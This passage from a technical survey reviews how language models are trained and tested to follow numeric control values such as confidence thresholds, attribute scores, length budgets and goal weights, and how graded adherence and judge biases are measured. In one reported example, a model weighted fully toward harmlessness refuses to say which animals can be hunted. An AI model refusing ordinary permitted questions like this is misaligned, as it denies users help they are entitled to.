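Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, did this for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every turn, they asked the model to rate one of the four states from 0 to 9, then removed the question so it wouldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They also built a probe for each state by comparing hidden states from responses written in opposite moods, such as bored and interested. Steering along a probe changed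 the tone of the responses in the expected direction, so the probes measured something relevant.

The ratings hardly matched the probes' scores for the response before the question. The rating followed the probe reliably in only 13 of the 32 combinations of eight models and four states. Even in those, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in the rating. During the conversations, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus went up while the probes' scores went down.

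The rating matched the probe better at the start of the model's reply to the rating question. There, the rating followed the probe in 19 combinations, and the probe explained 13.6% of the variation. However, the rating question itself had moved the probe's score by about 3 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response moved it just as far. So the rating weakly reflected a state that the question had helped create. The match may also be partly circular, because the probe read the same hidden state that produced the rating.

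Steering the model along the probed direction changed the ratings as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so they carried some information. But they weren't specific. The rating followed its own probe more closely than any of the other three in only 9 combinations, and the models' ratings of themselves were nearly as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models didn't match the earlier state any better. These results show that "interest 7" is poor evidence of how interested the model's previous response was, even by the model's own internal measure. They don't show whether a model has feelings, and Martorell and Bianchi take no position on that.

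Stating a threshold in the prompt can also change a model's measured confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence after the prompt had stated a threshold, the measurement already reflected that threshold. It predicted whether the model would decline to answer so well that including the threshold added almost nothing to the prediction. They therefore relied on confidence from the first phase, when the model couldn't decline.

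### Does a good figure mean the model will obey?

Some evidence suggests that a model that reports its confidence well can also be trusted to follow a confidence threshold. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence by picking one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, the chosen phrase predicted whether the model would decline to answer, with and without a stated threshold, even after the researchers controlled for the probability of the answer. In Gemma 3 27B, probes of the hidden state just before the answer predicted both the phrase (R² = 0.39) and the probability (R² = 0.58). The confidence a model reports and the confidence it acts on therefore seem to have a common source.

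The phrases correlated only loosely with the probabilities, though, at about 0.3 to 0.4. They were also worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet they still helped to predict the decision. So a model can act on a self-assessment that is less accurate than other information it has.

GPT-4o provides the clearest evidence against the idea. After rescaling, the confidence measured from its answer probabilities was close to ideal, with an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90, but its tipping points were still tens of points too low. GPT-4o didn't write this confidence figure itself, so the case isn't a direct test. But it does show that a good confidence signal isn't enough if the model compares it with the threshold incorrectly. Gemma's results with the paraphrases support the same conclusion, because the new wording made it obey a threshold without any training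 to improve its confidence.

A direct test would give a model thresholds to obey both before and after training such as ConfTuner. Li and colleagues instead tested whether better confidence figures helped models correct their own answers and helped software decide when to pass a question to a stronger model. Wang and colleagues tested similar uses. In such systems the model reports a number and software acts on it, so the model never has to follow a threshold. Another approach is to train models on thresholds themselves, which Terven and colleagues have tested with thresholds absent from training.

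The clinic could divide the work in the same way. The model would always give an answer and a confidence figure, and ordinary software would show the answer only if the figure was at least 75%. This would remove the blurred and misplaced cutoff, because software compares numbers exactly, but the figures themselves would be no more accurate. If the model reported 95% for nearly everything, the software would show nearly everything. The clinic would therefore need to check the figures against known answers before choosing a cutoff.

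## Training on control values, and values absent from training

A developer can train a model to follow the numbers in its instructions. The usual method is *attribute-conditioned training*. Each training example combines a prompt, a response and a score for some quality of the response, and the model learns to write the response when given the prompt and the score. After training, a user puts a score in the prompt to get a response with that score.

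No training set covers every number that people will write, so researchers test models on *held-out values*, which are control values they keep out of training. If a model trains on confidence thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, a test at 0.65 measures interpolation because 0.65 lies between trained values. A test at 0.95 measures extrapolation because 0.95 lies above all of them. A model can do well at 0.65 and badly at 0.95, so a claim that it "generalizes" means little unless we know which kind of value the researchers tested.

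### Scores from 0 to 4

SteerLM, a method that researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia introduced in 2023, is an early example. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, describe four steps:

1. People score a set of responses, and a model learns to predict those scores from the text.
2. This predictor scores the responses in another dataset.
3. A language model trains on that dataset, with each response's scores in its prompt.
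4. The trained model writes new responses, which serve as further training data.

Rewards-in-Context later used the same idea for competing goals. For HelpSteer, about 200 people scored 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their guidelines defined every level, so a complexity of 0 meant language children can understand, 2 meant a high school education was probably enough, and 4 meant the professional language of a lawyer or scientist.

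The researchers then trained Llama 2 70B, leaving out the fourth step because it had helped very little. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters. The complexity scale runs from children's language to experts' language, but raising the requested complexity increased the reading grade, an estimate of the school year a text suits, only from 8.5 to 9.1.

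The reading grade may understate the effect, because it depends only on the length of words and sentences. At low complexity, the model described gravity as a force that pulls everything together, and at high complexity as the curvature of spacetime. A physicist would consider that a big difference, but little of it would show up in the reading grade. The paper reports measurements only for the ends of each range, so it doesn't show whether the levels between them were evenly spaced.

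### Levels with few examples

The scores in the data were far from evenly spread. This table includes HelpSteer2, a dataset of 21,362 responses that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected with stronger models and at least three annotators per response:

| Quality | HelpSteer, average | HelpSteer, standard deviation | HelpSteer2, average | HelpSteer2, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
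| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 0.98 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 0.99 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 0.77 | 3.64 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 0.82 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.76 |

A complexity score of 4 is more than three standard deviations above the average in both datasets, so expert-level responses must be rare. Given the average and standard deviation for coherence in HelpSteer2, at most about 6% of its responses can have scored 0 or 1.

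Control values that are rare in the training data have little influence on training. If 1% of the examples have a complexity of 4, they supply roughly 1% of the training signal, and a model that treated 4 exactly like 3 would have almost the same average training loss. We should therefore expect models to follow the requested value least reliably at the ends of a scale where training examples are scarce.

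Some combinations of scores are rare too. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so the data contained few responses that were helpful but incorrect, or correct but unhelpful. A model trained on this data has little chance to learn how to change one without the other. Verbosity and helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.06, so a model can learn to change them separately much more easily.

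The same level can also mean different things in different datasets. HelpSteer2's responses were three times as long as HelpSteer's, but their average verbosity rating was only about half a point higher. The researchers had requested a complexity and verbosity of 4 by default with HelpSteer, but found that requesting 2 for both gave better responses with HelpSteer2.

### Checking the output against the request

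Nothing in the original SteerLM training checks what the model writes when it sees a particular score. The model learns to imitate responses that had a 2 for complexity, but no one scores its own attempts at a 2. The HelpSteer2 paper gives this as the reason for SteerLM 2.0, which adds a step:

1. The trained model writes ten responses to each prompt, with the desired scores in the prompt.
2. The predictor estimates how likely each response is to have those scores.
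3. Training makes the responses that fit the request well more likely, and the others less likely.

Bayes' rule determines how far the probabilities should move:

P(response | prompt, scores) ∝ P(scores | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt)

The left side is the ideal model's probability of writing a response. The right side combines the predictor's estimate of the chance that the response has the requested scores with an ordinary language model's probability of writing the response without any request. Suppose two responses are equally likely without a request. If the predictor gives the first a 60% chance of having the requested scores and the second a 20% chance, the ideal model should write the first three times as often as the second.

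After two rounds of this training, Llama 3 70B's score on MT Bench, a test of conversation quality, rose from 8.17 to 8.28. The training targeted only one combination of scores (4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, 2 for complexity and verbosity), and the evaluation measured general quality rather than how closely outputs matched the requested scores. The method should bring outputs closer to those scores, but this experiment doesn't test whether requesting a complexity of 1 or 3 produces text at that level.

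### Noisy labels flatten the response

Even perfect learning can give a response curve that is too flat, if the scores in the training data contain random errors. Suppose each response has a true complexity, and the annotator's label equals this true value plus noise. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the responses with a given label have this average true complexity:

average true value = mean + slope × (label − mean)

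slope = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If true complexity has a variance of 1 and the label noise has a variance of 0.5, the slope of true complexity on the label is 1/1.5, or 0.67. With a mean of 2, responses labelled 4 have an average true complexity of 3.33, partly because noise raised many of their labels. Responses labelled 0 average 0.67. A model that learns this data perfectly will write at a complexity of 3.33 when a user requests 4. More examples with the same noise won't fix this, and a rank correlation won't detect it.

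Real scores between 0 and 4 can't be exactly normal, but annotators disagree enough for this to matter. *HelpSteer2* measures agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After many improvements and filters, agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for complexity. Weighted kappa is roughly the share of the variance in one annotator's scores that other annotators would reproduce, so it can be used to estimate the slope. Training on a single annotator's complexity scores would give a slope of about 0.43. Averaging three annotators' scores would divide the noise variance by three and raise the slope to about 0.69.

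SteerLM partly avoids annotators' errors because it trains the language model on a predictor's scores instead of directly on theirs. A good predictor learns the average score people would give a text, so individual errors mostly cancel out. But when a score is hard to predict, the predictor outputs something close to the overall average, which makes extreme scores even rarer in the training data.

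Word-count labels have no such noise, because software can count the words in every response exactly. If label noise causes flat response curves, training on word counts should give a slope close to 1.

### Between the trained values

When a model is trained on the levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the training objective sums its errors at only those levels, so training does not constrain its behavior at 2.5.

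How a model responds to a control value absent from training depends mostly on how it represented numbers before that training. If its hidden states place 2.5 between 2 and 3, its output will probably fall between those levels too. If it responds mainly to the string, it may treat "2.5" as a 2 or mix the styles for 2 and 5. Probes suggest that models encode magnitude well enough to produce the in-between output, but the test-tube errors show that similar digits can still cause mistakes in small models.

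A developer can also make 2.5 an in-between input by design. Samuel, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *CIE*, don't write the requested length as digits at all. They give the model two new embeddings, one for the lowest length and one for the highest, and software blends them:

e = α × e_low + (1 − α) × e_high

α = (highest length − requested length) / (highest length − lowest length)

With a range of 0 to 200 words, for example, a request for 50 words gives an α of 0.75, so the blend is three quarters "low" and one quarter "high". The software adds this blend to the end of the instruction as if it were one more token. Requests for 50 and 51 words therefore produce almost identical inputs, whereas 199 and 200 written in digits do not.

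Samuel and colleagues trained three models on responses of 1 to 200 words, with roughly equal numbers of short, medium and long ones. They then gave each model 1,000 instructions at ten lengths from 20 to 200 words. The first two columns of results compare CIE with the untrained models, which received the instruction to answer in exactly that many words. The last two, from a separate test, compare it with Ruler, a method that uses a separate token for each length and trained on the same data:

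| Model | Within 10%, prompt only | Within 10%, CIE | Within 10 words, Ruler | Within 10 words, CIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 72% | 49% | 66% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 68% | 62% | 72% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 15% | 63% | 40% | 46% |

CIE's average output lengths almost exactly matched the requested lengths. We would expect this from labels without noise, although the experiment didn't vary the noise.

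The CIE paper attributes the method's advantage over Ruler to its continuous signal. Similar lengths have similar embeddings, so what the model learns about 100 words also helps with 105, and it needs fewer examples per length. If so, the advantage should be largest when examples are scarce. In the paper's test with Llama, however, CIE led by only 1.3 percentage points (13.1% versus 11.8%) with a quarter of the training data, and by 16.3 with all of it. Something else about the method may be responsible for much of the difference.

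The experiment also lacks a model trained on the same data with the length written in digits. Without it, we can't tell how much of CIE's lead over ordinary prompts comes from blended embeddings and how much from training on lengths. The method interpolates between two embeddings, but the experiment didn't test it on lengths missing from training, because the training responses covered the whole range from 1 to 200 words.

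### Many budgets or only five

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, kept the digits and trained on a very large number of values instead. They added "Think for *n* tokens" to math problems, with *n* drawn evenly from 100 to 4,000, and trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters using this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |tokens requested − tokens used|

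Missing the budget by 500 tokens lowers the score by 0.15 points, so a correct answer counts for far more than a precise length. The model still learned to follow the budget closely. On math problems with budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, its average length was within about 3% of the budget. By comparison, the untrained Qwen3-8B exceeded a budget of 256 tokens by 69%.

The 3% figure can understate how far individual responses were from the budget, because the formula averages the lengths before comparing them with the budget, so long and short responses can cancel out. But the paper's plots suggest that most individual lengths were also close to the budget.

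All four test budgets were inside the training range, and with batches of 128 over 700 updates, most of the possible budgets probably came up in training. So the results are good evidence that a small model can learn thousands of control values from digits, but not that it can handle an unseen one. Aggarwal and Welleck did test the model on unfamiliar tasks, such as law school admission questions and general knowledge. The error on these rose to between 20 and 40%, mainly at large budgets on questions that don't need much reasoning. Evidently, a model that has learned to follow a number in one kind of task may follow it less well in another.

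According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company NAVER used the same rewards but trained on only five budgets (1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens) so that the model would learn faster. That may be sensible if users will only ever choose from those five, but it also allows the model to memorize five amounts of reasoning. Testing it with a budget of 3,000 or 12,000 tokens would be a good way to find out whether it did.

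### Beyond the trained range

Extrapolation is harder because even a smooth response curve can continue in many ways past the last trained value. CIE avoids extrapolation because its software moves any request outside the range to the nearest limit. If the upper limit is 200 words, a request for 300 gives the model the same input as a request for 200. The response curve is therefore flat and predictable beyond the range.

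Another option is to give the model a signal that has the same range for every length. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025) uses a signal that reflects how much of the text is complete rather than its target length. The signal, which the paper describes as impatience, is a wave whose frequency rises steadily until the text should end. A half-finished summary should get the same signal whether the target is 100 words or 1,000, so a text longer than any in training need not produce unfamiliar signals. The paper reports that its summarization model could hit lengths absent from training. The output does extrapolate, but software does the arithmetic, and the model doesn't need to represent 1,000 as more than 100.

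*Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) mixed the parameters of two versions of a model, trained toward opposite ends of a trait. As the mix moved from one version to the other, the trait changed smoothly and the text stayed fluent. The mix could also go somewhat past either version, but beyond a certain point the text deteriorated sharply and its scores became unpredictable.

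The mixing weight there is a real quantity, so this failure can't come from misreading a number. Changes in the parameters stopped producing corresponding changes in the quality. Similarly, a model that correctly treats 12 as more than 10 might still be unable to write at formality 12 out of 10.

### Correcting course toward a target

Most training for qualities such as helpfulness pushes a score as high as possible. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, argue that a requested level calls for a different objective. If R is the score of a text and τ is the target, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the objective is to minimize the average squared distance:

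average of (R − τ)² = (average R − τ)² + variance of R

As the right side shows, this penalizes a model if its average score is off target or if its scores vary too much from one text to the next. A model that alternated between the lowest and highest levels would hit a middle target on average, but its scores would have a very high variance.

To pursue this objective while the model writes, the researchers train a small network to predict the final score from the hidden state of an unfinished text. Each time the model chooses a token, software compares the prediction V with the target and edits the hidden state h:

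h ← h − α × (gradient of (V − τ)²)

The gradient is proportional to V − τ, the prediction minus the target. If the target is level 3 out of 4, τ is 0.75. A prediction of 0.60 leads to an upward push, 0.70 to a smaller upward push, and 0.90 to a downward push. Ordinary activation steering adds the same push however strong the quality already is, which may be one reason it ruins the text when the push is too large.

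This system treats a request for 2.5 like any other, as a target of 0.625 on a continuous scale. Targets must fall between 0 and 1. The method still depends on the training data, since a predictor trained on few expert-level texts may recognize them poorly.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini hit the requested scores considerably more often with this method than with the alternatives tested, both on HelpSteer2 and on a set of coding tasks. The researchers also used the method to generate training examples at chosen levels. A developer could use such examples to add data at the ends of a scale, where examples are scarce, and then train a model to follow scores in the prompt without any editing.

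### Thresholds of 65, 85 and 95%

In October 2026, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues reported a test with properly held-out values in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, with prompts telling it to answer only if its probability of being correct was above a threshold. The training thresholds were 60, 75 and 90%. The main tests used 65 and 85%, and a smaller test added 95%.

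The reward was 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one, and 0 for "IDK", where τ is the threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer gained 0.15 and a wrong one lost 0.85. As with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, answering had a higher expected reward than "IDK" only when the chance of being correct was above the threshold.

A control version of the model was trained on the same questions with the same thresholds in its prompts, but its reward always used 75%, so training did not encourage it to treat 60% differently from 90%. If a model learns what the number means from the reward, the ordinary version should respond to the threshold more strongly than the control.

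It did not. When the threshold rose from 65 to 85%, the share of questions answered fell by 2.03 percentage points in the ordinary version and by 2.23 points in the control. The smaller test put the same 200 questions to each version at all six thresholds. These are the percentages of questions answered, with each trained version averaged over three training runs:

| Threshold | Used in training? | Untrained model | Reward follows the threshold | Reward fixed at 75% | Separate selector |
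|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 78.0 | 29.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 65% | No, between | 78.5 | 30.8 | 47.3 | 42.3 |
| 75% | Yes | 78.0 | 30.3 | 47.5 | 33.5 |
| 85% | No, between | 77.0 | 28.8 | 45.3 | 18.8 |
| 90% | Yes | 75.5 | 26.5 | 43.7 | 10.3 |
| 95% | No, beyond | 75.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 1.3 |

Training cut the share of questions the model answered from about 78% to about 30%, but it hardly changed the effect of the threshold. As the threshold rose from 60 to 95%, the share answered fell by 5.3 points in the ordinary version, 3.3 in the control and 3.0 in the untrained model. The trained model had learned to be cautious in general, and most of its weak response to the threshold was probably there before training.

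The model handled the held-out thresholds well only in a narrow sense. Its results at 65 and 85% were within a few answers of those at the neighboring thresholds, and the decline continued at 95%. But the curve is almost flat, and a model that ignored the threshold would also give consistent results at unseen values. Interpolation is therefore only worth testing once the model clearly distinguishes the trained values from each other.

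The answers didn't become much more reliable either. In the ordinary version, 73.2% of them were correct at a threshold of 60% and 75.5% at a threshold of 95%. Terven and colleagues graded by exact match, which rejects some valid answers. When they reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct ones that the software had marked wrong. The true accuracy was so somewhat higher, but grading errors can't explain why the model still answered about a quarter of the questions when the prompt required 95% confidence.

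Terven and colleagues point out a weakness in the reward that may help explain this. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and training compared each one's reward with the average of the other seven. If all eight are answers rather than "IDK", τ lowers every reward by the same amount and cancels out. For example, if three of the eight are correct, a correct answer beats the average of the others by 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71, whether the threshold is 60% or 90%. The threshold affects training only when some of the eight are answers and others are "IDK". The researchers don't claim that this caused the weak response, and a different setup might well teach thresholds better. Training was also brief, with only 504 questions.

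The last column of the table comes from a system that divides the work, as the clinic could. The prompt tells the original model to answer even when it is unsure, a separately trained selector estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and software compares this estimate with the threshold. If the model declines anyway, the question counts as unanswered. The selector was trained without thresholds, yet the share of questions answered fell steadily from 45.7% to 1.3% as the threshold rose. At every threshold, the share of given answers that were correct was above the required level. At 95%, the system gave only about eight answers over three runs, all correct.

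Software that compares two numbers handles an unseen threshold as easily as a familiar one, but unfamiliar questions are harder. When the researchers moved the same selector to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, 43% of its answers in the main test were wrong.

### Which weights to train on

Weights between competing goals run from 0 to 1, so a model never has to extrapolate beyond that range. A developer must still choose how often each weight appears in training. MOC used eleven fixed pairs of weights. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) drew weights from a continuous distribution and asked which distribution works best.

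Their prompts begin with phrases such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and Llama 2 7B learns by reinforcement learning to maximize the weighted total of the scores. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which for two goals has one setting if it treats them equally. The formula for the distribution gives these shares:

| Setting | Weights within 0.1 of either end | Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
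|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (favors the ends) | 41% | 13% |
| 1 (all weights equally likely) | 20% | 20% |
| 5 (favors the middle) | 0.2% | 47% |

How much training coverage the ends of a scale need depends on the goals being traded off, and Lee and colleagues argue that developers can't know this in advance. At the setting of 5, only about one training prompt in 500 had a weight close to 0 or 1. For humor and helpfulness, the range of trade-offs the model could reach collapsed at this setting, and favoring the ends in training recovered much of it. For harmlessness and helpfulness, however, the setting of 5 did best of the three. The model seems to have applied what it learned from weights in the middle to the ends.

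The method changes the distribution during training. All weights start out equally likely. In each round, the algorithm samples some weights, checks how well the current model scores with them, and shifts the distribution toward those where the model scores worst. Then the model trains on weights from the new distribution. On both pairs of goals, this method matched or beat all three fixed settings. One training run took about 9 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 102 hours for training a separate model for each of eleven weights.

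One example shows how the answers changed with the weights. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed deer, ducks and other game with the full weight on helpfulness. With equal weights, it gave a similar list but added advice to check local laws and get a license. With the full weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The equal-weight answer is a compromise, though much closer to the helpful answer than to the refusal.

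The test weights ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Because training could draw any weight in that range, none was strictly held out. Lee and colleagues did test goals absent from training. They took a model trained on one pair of goals and tested it on the other pair, changing only the goals named in the prompt. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's with the same prompts.

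They conclude that the model learned to read a stated preference and act on it, not just how to respond to two particular goals. The result supports this, but both pairs of goals include helpfulness. A model that had learned only to be more or less helpful on request could cover part of the new range without knowing how to trade helpfulness for anything else.

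## How to verify graded adherence

Many of the tests described so far could show that a number affects a model's output, but fewer could have shown that the model was not using the number as a quantity. To show that, researchers must decide beforehand which results would count against the model. Suppose they ask a model for emails with a formality from 0 to 10.

### The main experiment

The measurement should not depend on the model under test. Software can measure length by counting words. For formality and reading difficulty, Chang and colleagues chose fixed formulas because a formula always gives the same text the same score, and anyone can check the calculation. If they had used a learned scorer, a large error might have come from the scorer rather than the model under test. They also confirmed that a judge model could detect changes in the same qualities, which guards against a formula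 that tracks something no reader would notice.

The levels should include unusual decimals as well as whole numbers, for example 1, 2.6, 3, 3.7, 4, 6, 6.4, 7, 8.8 and 10. If the emails average 0.40 on the formality measure at level 3 and 0.50 at level 4, they should average about 0.47 at 3.7. They would average 0.50 if the model rounds 3.7 to 4, and 0.40 if it responds only to the first digit. Outsiders don't know which numbers were in a commercial chat model's training data, so unusual decimals are the best substitute for held-out values.

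Using more levels also makes a perfect ranking by luck less likely. Five outputs in random order are perfectly ranked once in 120 times, and their rank correlation is at least 0.9, meaning at most one swap of neighbors, once in 24 times. Someone who tried 20 models on a single prompt each would have a 15% chance of seeing at least one perfect ranking even if the number had no effect on any of them. With ten levels, the chance of a perfect order is about 1 in 3.6 million. Averaging over many prompts also reduces the effect of luck. Labroo and colleagues averaged over 75 items, and random orderings would then almost never give an average rank correlation outside the range from −0.15 to 0.15.

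Testing many prompts usually gives a more precise estimate than repeating a few prompts many times. Suppose a step up in the requested length adds 10 words on average, with a standard deviation of 20 words between prompts, and repeated outputs to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 30 words. With 50 prompts and 10 outputs each per level, the standard error of the estimated step is about 3.4 words, which is small enough to detect the step. With 5 prompts and 100 outputs each, it is about 9.1 words, which is too large to detect the step reliably. Some repeats are still necessary because one output per prompt can't show how much the model varies at a single level.

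The choice of prompts also matters. Chang and colleagues point out that collections of real requests contain many like "more formal and longer" and few like "more formal but shorter". A model could do well on such a collection by always changing formality and length together. They therefore drew their targets evenly from the whole space of combinations.

Each prompt should also be run without a number, to find the model's default level. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used a similar baseline for activation steering and dropped cases where the unsteered output already showed the target quality, such as a formal tone in a summary of an academic paper. That makes sense for testing whether steering succeeded, but a graded test should keep those prompts, because a low number then has to make the text less formal than the default.

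The results then need at least five separate figures:

| Figure | How to get it | A problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Rank correlation between levels and average readouts | Level 6 comes out more formal than level 7 |
| Slope | Line fitted to the average readouts | Ten levels cover only a third of the range |
| Target error | Average distance between readout and request | Every text is 80 words too long |
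| Spread | Standard deviation of repeated outputs at one level | Requests for 5 give a mix of 0s and 10s |
| Side effects | Slopes of readouts that nobody asked to change | More formal emails are also longer |

A combined score, such as LIFEBench's length score, is convenient for ranking models but doesn't show which of these went wrong. Target error also needs a baseline. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had a median overall error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random.

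Outputs from the same prompt resemble each other, so 5,000 outputs from 50 prompts aren't 5,000 independent observations. Martorell and Bianchi had the same problem with repeated ratings from the same conversations. They used a mixed model, a regression that estimates an overall slope for each language model while letting each conversation have its own starting point and slope. The same analysis would work for control values, with prompts in place of conversations.

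### Four control conditions

A clean response curve can still have the wrong cause. Four changes to the prompt help to find out:

| Change to the prompt | If the number works as a quantity | If it works as a label |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant number, such as "draft 7 of 10" | It has no effect on formality | Formality may follow it |
| Reverse the scale, so that 0 is the most formal | The slope changes sign and keeps its size | The slope stays as it was or vanishes |
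| Use a scale from 0 to 100 | 37 gives the same formality as 3.7 did | Outputs shift or bunch at a few levels |
| Describe the levels in words, without digits | Digits allow finer steps than words do | Digits and words give the same few levels |

One control is to vary an irrelevant number in the prompt, such as a draft number. Takagi and colleagues found that numbers in the example questions pulled a model's numeric answers toward them, so a stray number could plausibly affect style too. If formality doesn't change with the draft number, the digits alone can't explain the main result. A stricter version borrows from *Variable names provide priors* (2026), which studied how language models predict numbers in tables and reassigned the column names so that no column kept its own. In a prompt with formality 8 and humor 2, the equivalent is to swap the two names. Each quality should then follow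 its new number.

If a model follows a reversed scale, it isn't relying on a fixed link between a digit and a style. If the slope changes sign but shrinks, the model probably understands the reversal but is still influenced by the usual meaning of a high number.

If a model writes in the same style at 3.7 out of 10 and 37 out of 100, it hasn't just memorized styles for ratings out of 10. A less familiar range, chosen at random, would be a stricter test. On a scale from 0 to 37, for example, 7 out of 10 becomes 25.9, and few texts can have taught a model to associate that number with a particular style. *Variable names provide priors* did something similar by multiplying every column by a random hidden factor, so that the values no longer had their usual size.

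Researchers should compare amounts as well as order across scales. *SCRIBE* (2026) varied the rating scale in a task where models rate how strongly concepts are associated. One version used a scale from 0 to 1, and another kept the scale from 0 to 6 but described every point in words. Between these versions, the correlations with the reference ratings differed by less than 0.01, while the squared errors differed by up to 16%. The models in this task were giving numbers rather than following them, but a change of scale could affect writing in the same way, shifting the amounts while preserving their order.

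Testing with words instead of digits shows what the model can do when it has no number to interpret. If "slightly formal" and "extremely formal" give very different emails but 2 and 9 give similar ones, the model can write across the range and the digits are the problem. If digits separate levels that the words don't, the model isn't just translating each number into one of those phrases. But Tabach's experiment showed that words are a poor measure of degree, so when different phrases give similar emails, the phrases themselves may be the reason.

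Some other way of varying the quality can serve as a further check that the intermediate levels are possible at all. *DIAL* (2026) provides one for instructions such as writing like Shakespeare. Like the slider tested on Qwen3-8B, it combines the model's predictions with and without the instruction, using a number α:

combined probability ∝ (probability without the instruction)^(1 − α) × (probability with it)^α

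An α of 1 gives the ordinary prompted model, 0.5 weakens the instruction and 2 exaggerates it. The researchers trained a small add-on network to imitate these combinations. As α rose from 0.5 to 2, the average score for expressing the requested concept rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2. When they instead wrote the level into the prompt, on a scale from 0 for "ignore" to 2 for "follow strongly", they didn't get fine-grained control. As with the slider, the weak point was probably how the model interpreted the number. Many people would also be puzzled if asked to follow an instruction "at level 1.3".

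A model that passes all four controls might still convert every scale to a fraction and choose from, say, 20 memorized styles. This would matter little to a user, who could still choose among 20 levels. A model trained on control values should also be compared with a version whose reward ignored the number in the prompt, like the one Terven and colleagues trained.

With 50 prompts, ten levels and ten repeats, each condition needs 5,000 outputs, and the main experiment plus four controls needs 25,000. Formulas can score these with very little compute. A judge model that compares every pair of levels in both orders makes 90 comparisons for each set of ten outputs, or 45,000 per condition.

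### When the readout is another language model

For qualities such as humor, the readout comes from a judge model, which can distort the response curve in several ways.

Position bias, which Labroo and colleagues guarded against, varies widely between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) gave three judges pairs of summaries in both orders and counted the verdicts that changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict in 908 cases. It preferred the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in one. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict in 329 cases, favoring the second position in 273 and the first in 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 142, split more evenly (68 and 38).

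If the judge picks the second text in both orders, averaging the verdicts gives each text half a point, which removes the favoritism but also discards the comparison. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when two texts are close in quality. Neighboring levels are likely to be the closest pairs, so a judge that can't tell a 6 from a 7 could make the writing model's resolution look worse than it is. Researchers should therefore report how often swapping the order changes the verdict at each distance between levels.

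They can also estimate the bias instead of averaging it away. Another paper called *DIAL* (2026), this one about judge models, describes statistical models of paired comparisons that include the effect of order. In a simple version, the log-odds that the first text wins equal its rating minus the second text's rating, plus a fixed bonus for coming first. But order sensitivity also varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison, which a fixed bonus would miss.

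Scoring one text at a time doesn't avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found, across six judges and four datasets, that judges favor certain positions in the list of possible scores. The paper's remedy is to reorder the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, which takes at least ten judgments per text for a ten-level scale.

The wording of the question also matters. The same survey describes a study in which words such as "more" and "less" pushed models' answers to comparison problems toward the word used. A judge should therefore be asked "Which email is more formal?" half the time and "Which email is less formal?" the other half.

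A more basic mistake is to include the requested level in the judge's prompt. If the prompt contains "write an email at formality 7", the judge may answer 7, and the target error will look tiny. The prompt needs to name the quality to score but not how much of it the user wanted. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instructed its judge to score only the generated continuation, not the text before it, and used separate calls to score the target concept and the writing quality. Separate calls help because only the quality check may need the original task. But leaving the number out is safer than telling the judge to ignore it. The output can also reveal the level, for example by opening with "Here is an email at formality 7". Chang and colleagues removed introductions and reasoning from their outputs before scoring them, though an email can still hint at its level in ways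 that software won't catch.

Blinding doesn't help if the judge and the writer have the same idea of the scale. Suppose both treat an ordinary polite email as a 9, while most people would call it a 6. The writer produces that email when asked for a 9, the judge scores it 9, and the measured target error is zero. The judge would still put emails in the right order, so its scores are better evidence of order than of target error.

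Research on judges hasn't measured this effect directly, but it shows that they treat their own writing differently. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated their own answers with how other models rated them, and found differences from −38% to +90% on one set of questions. Some models rated their own answers too low, so no single correction works for all of them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges may prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

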